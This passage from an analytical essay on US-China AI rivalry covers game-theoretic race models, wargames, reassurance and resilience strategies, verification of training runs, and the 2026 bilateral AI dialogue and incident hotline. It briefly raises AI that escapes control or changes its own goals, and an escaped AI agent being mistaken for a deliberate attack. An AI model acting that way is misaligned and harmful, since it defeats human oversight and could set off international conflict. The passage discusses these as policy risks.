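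If the shared cost rises to 30 and China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, scoring 60 instead of 50. Neither country would want to abandon a joint slowdown once it had begun. Abraham and her coauthors call this a coordination game, and it is close to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

The result changes at a shared cost of 20. In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if **(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**. The left side is a country's expected gain from accelerating when its rival does not, which here is 0.25 × 80, or 20.

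### Other numbers that change the result

The prisoner's dilemma can also disappear without a larger shared cost. If c stays at 10, it disappears when x rises above 37.5%, because accelerating then does little to improve a country's chance of being first. It also disappears when B rises above 60. B would be high if the second country could soon copy the winner's AI. If coming second were better than coming first, neither country would have a reason to accelerate.

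Fear of a decisive strategic advantage makes it harder for both countries to keep holding back. RAND assumes that the country that finishes second gains something, but a government that expected its rival to overthrow it would expect a large loss. If the payoff for finishing second, B, were −100, the shared cost would have to exceed 50 before holding back together became stable.

Even when holding back is stable, it requires trust. In the right-hand column, a country that holds back alone gets only 10, so it must be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back too. If the shared cost were 100, being 20% sure would be enough. Abraham and colleagues stress that countries need ways to check on each other, because in every version of their game a country wants to accelerate if it thinks its rival will.

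This result depends on the assumption that the second country to accelerate adds no further risk. Once China has accelerated, the United States suffers the shared harm anyway and might as well try to win. Suppose instead that one country accelerating did 10 units of harm to each country, but both accelerating did more than 30. Each would then prefer to accelerate if its rival held back, and to hold back if its rival accelerated. Each would also have a reason to accelerate first and make its own acceleration hard to stop, in the hope that the other would give way. RAND mentions this kind of added harm as a possible change to the model but does not work out the consequences.

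The model also assumes that both governments agree about the benefits and risks. If Washington put the shared cost at 30 and Beijing put it at 10, Beijing would accelerate regardless of what Washington did. Washington would expect this and accelerate too, even though it saw the danger. Both would also accelerate if both put the cost at 30 but each wrongly thought the other put it at 10. Restraint therefore requires each government to be worried about AI and to know that the other is worried too.

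### How the expected date of AGI affects the choice

Abraham and her coauthors also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Until then, countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. They can agree to hold back, but if one accelerates, both then accelerate for good.

Suppose each round is a year and the payoffs for AGI are those in the left-hand column, where both countries accelerate if they choose only once. Suppose also that each country earns 1 a year from ordinary AI while both hold back and 0 while both accelerate, and that a country that breaks the agreement earns 3 in the first year.

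| Chance of AGI each year | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from breaking the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69 | 54.7 |
| 50% | 61 | 61.5 |

If AGI seems distant, the threat of a long race is enough to keep both countries to an agreement to slow down. If there is an even chance of AGI each year, a country does slightly better by breaking the agreement, because the other may have no time to respond. A government could therefore abandon a slowdown just because it came to believe that AGI was close. The threat also works only if each country can detect when the other speeds up.

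Oddly, the chance of AGI each year in the model is the same whether or not the countries accelerate. If holding back also delayed AGI, countries would collect the returns from ordinary AI for longer, which would make a slowdown more attractive as long as those returns were positive.

### Root's model of sabotage and preemptive strikes

In RAND's first model, countries can race but cannot attack each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, adds sabotage. The United States and China again choose once. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. MAIM's supporters expect this result, but in Root's model it leaves both countries worse off than cooperation would.

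Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough could produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each makes the competition more intense and less stable. The last version of the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to more countries. These dangers could make cooperation to limit the spread of AGI worthwhile.

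Both RAND papers find that countries have more reason to cooperate when they take shared dangers into account. They differ on the effect of repeated play. Abraham and her coauthors find that it makes restraint possible, while Root finds that it makes matters worse. Root's wonder weapons may help explain the difference. Countries cooperate in a long game because each can punish the other later, but a country that expects to be disarmed next year cannot count on being able to punish its rival.

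Neither paper can show how likely a sabotage campaign is, because the modelers chose the payoffs. The worked example above leads to a race or a joint slowdown depending on whether the shared loss is 10 or 30, and nobody has measured the real loss. The algebra in Abraham and her coauthors' model is neutral, as they claim, but the results depend heavily on their decisions to allow only two choices and make AGI certain. The model also gives the two countries no chance to bargain over a settlement, which is central to Fearon's and Powell's models.

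A model can show which disagreements matter. Two analysts who disagree about whether the United States and China are bound to race can look for the source of their disagreement in A, B, x or c. If they disagree about B, for instance, better evidence on how quickly a follower can copy a leader might settle the matter. Abraham and her coauthors suggest that China may care more about putting AI to use than about building it first. If so, the gap between A and B would be smaller for China than for the United States, and the model's assumption that the two countries have the same payoffs would be wrong.

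### Predicting a crisis and preparing for one

Exercises cannot show how likely an attack is. A session that begins with a Chinese crash program provides no evidence about whether China will start one. Six runs would also be too few to estimate how officials usually respond. If nobody had recommended force in any of six sessions, that would still be statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 39%, even if the participants were typical of the officials who would decide. Players also don't face the same pressures as real leaders, because a wrong decision in an exercise won't kill anyone or cost the players an election or their jobs.

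Girven defends the exercises on different grounds, writing that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". They are meant to show a government which decisions and abilities it might need before it needs them. This is a good defense of Two Moonshots, because one session can be enough to reveal a gap in a plan. If experienced officials cannot agree on what AGI means or how to check a company's claim to have built it, it is useful to discover this in an exercise.

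That defense applies less fully to Intelligence Rising, because many of its players already worked on AI risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. All the conference games took place at meetings of effective altruists, whose movement is unusually concerned about AI. Such players' knowledge of the subject helps them make realistic moves, but they may also share assumptions that other officials would question. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players' increased worry afterward is not independent evidence that the risks are large.

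AI models could make up for the small number of runs. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which had models from different companies play the leaders in simulated nuclear crises, argues that models can play thousands of games that would be too expensive to run with people. But the models behaved differently from one another. Claude managed escalation much as a sophisticated human might, while GPT tended to be too optimistic. A researcher who ran a thousand games with one model would learn a lot about that model, but could apply the results to human leaders only after showing that those leaders make similar choices.

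### The lack of Chinese players and survey experiments

None of the exercises described here is reported to have included Chinese officials as players. Of the Intelligence Rising games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, 7 in the United States, 6 in other European countries and 1 in Singapore, and the other 8 were entirely online. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Those sessions were about AI safety and cyber misuse, not a race between the United States and China.

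An exercise without Chinese players cannot show how Beijing would interpret an American move. The Intelligence Rising facilitators describe the China in their games as more consistent and rational about reducing risk than the United States, but this may reflect how mostly Western players imagine China more than it reflects China itself. The facilitators also found that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and playing a Chinese leader is presumably harder.

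There also appears to be no published survey experiment on preventive force against an AI program. Such an experiment could help answer a question that Two Moonshots leaves open, whether believing in first-mover advantage causes people to favor aggressive action. Researchers could tell half of the respondents that a rival's lead in AI would be permanent, and the other half that it would last a few months. If respondents were assigned at random and the first group was more willing to support sabotage or a strike, the belief would be the likely cause.

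One of the closest studies, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), surveys support for military AI in nine countries. It asks respondents whether war is sometimes necessary to protect their country's interests, and whether their country should use every means, including force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. These questions measure general attitudes to force, so someone could answer yes to both and still oppose bombing a data center to stop what its owner might build there.

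## Measures meant to reduce the fear of falling behind

A government has less reason to attack early if it expects the coming shift in power to be smaller, slower, easier to see or less threatening. Most proposals for a safer AI race pursue one of these goals, and several risk undermining another. For example, building a data center underground protects it from sabotage but makes it harder for a rival to monitor.

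### How a leading state could show restraint

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could show that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using a decisive strategic advantage to destroy another state. Their measures are either costly signals or foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal is a burden that a government would take on only if it meant what it said. For example, moving troops to a border during a crisis signals resolve, because a government that planned to give in would not want to pay for the move. A foreclosure guarantee goes further and makes trampling difficult or impossible, whatever the government later wants.

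The most familiar costly signal is a public promise, which damages a country's reputation if broken. A state can also bear a cost in advance, bear it in installments, or bear an advance cost that its later conduct can reduce.

Many of the practical proposals concern the US government's own use of AI. Developers could write respect for foreign sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Hardware could block the development of models with certain capabilities. Patell and Guest also look at personnel, rules for using AI inside the government, highly classified programs and the president's war powers. Their more speculative ideas, such as escrow, depend partly on technology that does not exist yet.

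### Why full credibility is hard

Beijing would learn nothing about American intentions from a promise of restraint, because a peaceful government and an aggressive one would both make it. An aggressive government that expected to gain more from dominating China than it would lose in reputation would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it.

Breaking a promise might also do little damage to a country's reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments can punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but only if they still exist. Money is a poor guarantee too, because a sum that looks enormous today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

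Full credibility may not be necessary, however. In the earlier bargaining example, the declining state attacks only if it thinks its regime has more than about a 28% chance of being destroyed. Suppose Chinese leaders were 80% sure that AI could give a decisive advantage and, if so, 80% sure that the United States would get it. Washington would then only have to persuade them that the chance of trampling in that case was below about 43%.

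Most of these measures bind the government, but private companies build the models. Patell and Guest respond that China may not distinguish between the companies and the government. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest also argue that reassuring China serves American interests, since a war would severely harm the United States even if it won.

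Restraint makes a shift in power less threatening, but it doesn't make the shift smaller or slower. It could also backfire, because a detailed American plan for not destroying China would suggest that Washington expected to be able to destroy it. Rules written into an AI model are weak evidence of restraint on their own, because Chinese officials could read the rules and still not know whether the American military was running another copy of the model without them.

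### Preparing to ride out a rival's lead

A country that could withstand its rival's lead in AI would have less reason to fear falling behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they change. The aim is for Washington to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options as possible for later. The paper does not offer a plan for winning the race or limiting its pace.

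Their model is the set of developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, most importantly second-strike capability. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller also writes that, besides making attacks fail, a state can threaten to retaliate or make peace more attractive by offering transparency or shared technology.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with reassurance and presents the result as an alternative to MAIM. He proposes four things:

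- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
- The United States would learn as much as possible about foreign AI programs and get better at identifying who was behind an attack.
- It would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
- It would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, prepare society to function through disruptions, and keep the ability to retaliate.

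Mazarr admits that the promises would not be enough by themselves. His confidence rests mostly on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields, because discoveries need testing and products need manufacturing. Neither country would then face a single moment at which it had to attack or submit. This fits Powell's finding that a slow shift leaves time for bargaining, but it also means that Mazarr's strategy is most reliable when progress is gradual, which is when governments need it least. If AI suddenly began to speed up its own development, they would have to rely on the promises he considers too weak.

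His proposals also conflict with each other. If both countries concealed their data centers, neither would know what he wants the United States to know about the other's progress. If each kept investing to avoid falling behind, each might mistake the other's spending for an attempt to win.

Both RAND proposals carry a further risk because protection takes time to build. Chinese leaders might tolerate an American lead partly because they think they could sabotage American data centers in an emergency. If the United States began a public program to harden those sites, they would know roughly how long they had left to act. The nuclear analogy is also weak here, because a protected data center can keep training the models that upset the balance of power, whereas a protected submarine helps preserve it.

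### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when neither government can tell how capable the other is or what it intends. In her chapter for the same collection, she argues that a faster and more transparent race could make states safer by giving them consistent expectations and a shared understanding of the risks. She also thinks AGI itself could help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

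Miles Brundage considers the speed of the race a danger in itself because it leads rivals to cut corners on safety and security. He says AI companies already do this, and the consequences grow as models improve. He forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and that it would make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to develop.

An invented example shows where they disagree. Suppose the uncertain period would last ten years, with a 2% risk of war each year, or about 18% in total. Shortening it to five years would cut the total to about 10% if the annual risk stayed the same. But if racing doubled the annual risk to 4%, the total would again be about 18%, and at 5% a year it would be about 23%.

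There are good reasons to expect the annual risk to rise. A faster shift in power leaves less time to make concessions or to study whether an attack is necessary. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competition gives companies a reason to keep their methods secret. Greater clarity might not help either, because a Chinese government that knew it was about to lose would have more reason to attack than one that was still unsure.

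Brundage therefore has the better case, at least for a race that one country might win outright. Kreps's argument is still relevant to slowdowns, because a slowdown would only prolong the uncertainty if the two countries got no better at judging each other's progress.

### The calls to pace AI development

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. He and Sam Altman of OpenAI each published another call for caution on November 30, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

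At a forum in Hong Kong soon afterward, prominent Chinese experts rejected the idea of slowing AI development. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered most. He wanted regulators to focus on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, which has safety standards and compulsory incident reports but no general limit on progress. The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, agreed with the Americans that AI had begun to improve itself, but he too preferred supervision to a slowdown. Although these men advise the government and do not speak for it, their reaction suggests that Beijing might not match an American slowdown.

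If the United States slowed down alone, the expected shift in power would become smaller and slower, which should ease China's fear. But it could also create a new fear in Washington. The average American lead is about seven months, so a six-month pause could use up most of it, although Chinese companies might also slow down somewhat because they would have fewer new American models to copy. Fear of decline would then move from the weaker country to the stronger one, which is more dangerous according to Copeland's theory.

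American officials already show signs of fearing that they will fall behind. After the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump can hold AI talks only because he is confident in the American lead. A pause that erased the lead might therefore end the talks.

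A joint slowdown would avoid this problem if each country could tell that the other was keeping to it.

### What inspectors could check

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because an inspector who wanted to tell military AI from civilian AI would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. Some facts about an AI program are nevertheless much easier to check than others:

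| Question | Possible evidence | Ways to hide the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does a country have? | Factory output, customs records | Smuggling, undeclared production, rentals abroad |
| Where are its large data centers? | Satellite images, power lines, cooling equipment | Many small sites, or a site inside a factory |
| Is a site training a large model? | Records kept by the chips, traffic between them | False records, training mixed with ordinary work |
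| How capable is the model? | Tests by outside evaluators | Withholding the best model |
| How good are its training methods? | Access to code and researchers | Refusing that access |

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to explain how it had trained the model. The inspectors could then repeat parts of the training to see whether the explanation matched the records.

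Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by checking a fairly small sample of chips. If the run used 2% of a country's declared chips, inspectors who checked 100 of the declared chips at random would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one used in the run. These checks would not detect a run on undeclared chips. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the computing power of the world's largest AI data center. An agreement would need a much more accurate chip count before inspections could provide much reassurance.

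A limit on compute would also weaken as software improved. At the rate CNAS estimates, two years of improvement would let a training run of the permitted size achieve what had once taken eight times as much compute. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or accept that it only delayed the shift in power.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognize instead of limiting AI in general. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would require military systems to carry watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to rich markets. The requirements could reduce the risk that one country would mistake the other's civilian system for a weapon. They would do less to reduce the fear of a permanent lead, because a civilian model that was very good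 at AI research might create one.

### How inspection could help an attacker

Inspectors who can confirm that a data center is obeying a limit may also learn where its power supply, cooling and security are weakest. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Vaynman and Andrew Coe argue that this is a common reason states reject agreements that would otherwise benefit them, since the monitoring needed to catch cheating can reveal enough to make an attack easier. Governments have had reason to worry about this since 1999, when American newspapers reported that Washington had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government.

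Revealing their location would matter less for the largest AI data centers, because satellites have already found them. Inspections there would mainly put the models and training methods at risk. A concealed site is protected mainly by the secrecy of its location, so a country that followed Mazarr's advice to hide its infrastructure would be reluctant to disclose it.

Inspectors might also confirm a rival's fear that it is falling behind. If they found that the United States was about to finish a model far more capable than any in China, Beijing would have a stronger reason to act. Verification works best alongside an agreed limit, because the inspectors' findings are then usually reassuring.

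### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation on AI followed until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The 2024 statement addresses the danger that a machine could start a nuclear war, but it does not constrain a leader who orders an attack because he expects his country's position to worsen if he waits.

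Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of the new dialogue in September 2026. At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold the next exchange in November, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account, China said that AI should remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. The US government also has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, as Centrum.cz's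 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. On November 20, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the November exchange was set for the 27th. In early December it was still unconfirmed whether the exchange had taken place, and no result was publicly known. Bessent had expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, listed more specific tasks, including a shared definition of "major risk" and rules on which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it does not.

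Neither agenda included limits on compute. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. He is probably right, but the separation also keeps the main source of China's fear of falling behind out of the AI talks. The separation is also incomplete, because the two governments prepared the November session through their trade negotiations. A new fight over chips or tariffs could therefore interrupt the dialogue when it was most needed.

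### What a crisis channel can do

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their leaders communicated. One of Khrushchev's messages during the crisis took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The hotline was a teletype link, not a telephone, so each government could translate a message carefully and think before answering.

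The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, during the war with Egypt. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American planes were on their way to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack. But the hotline could not ensure that messages were true. When President Carter used it in 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, a claim Carter did not believe.

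Johnson knew where his planes were going and why, but an American president might not know what a private company's AI agent had done inside a Chinese network, or whether it was still running. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He says they would also need technical staff for the channel and a way to protect sensitive information.

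The September agreement did not settle most of this. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. Kyle Chan expects the channel to cover accidents that do serious harm, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

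A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments might be less likely to refuse contact through an AI incident channel if technical staff ran it, because they could exchange facts without appearing to make concessions.

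A reliable communication channel could keep an escaped AI agent from looking like a deliberate attack. But it would not shrink or slow the expected shift in power, so it would not reassure a government that correctly understood its rival's progress and feared the result. The 1963 hotline did not limit missiles either. The first Soviet-American agreement to do that came in 1972, after satellites let each side count the other's launchers.
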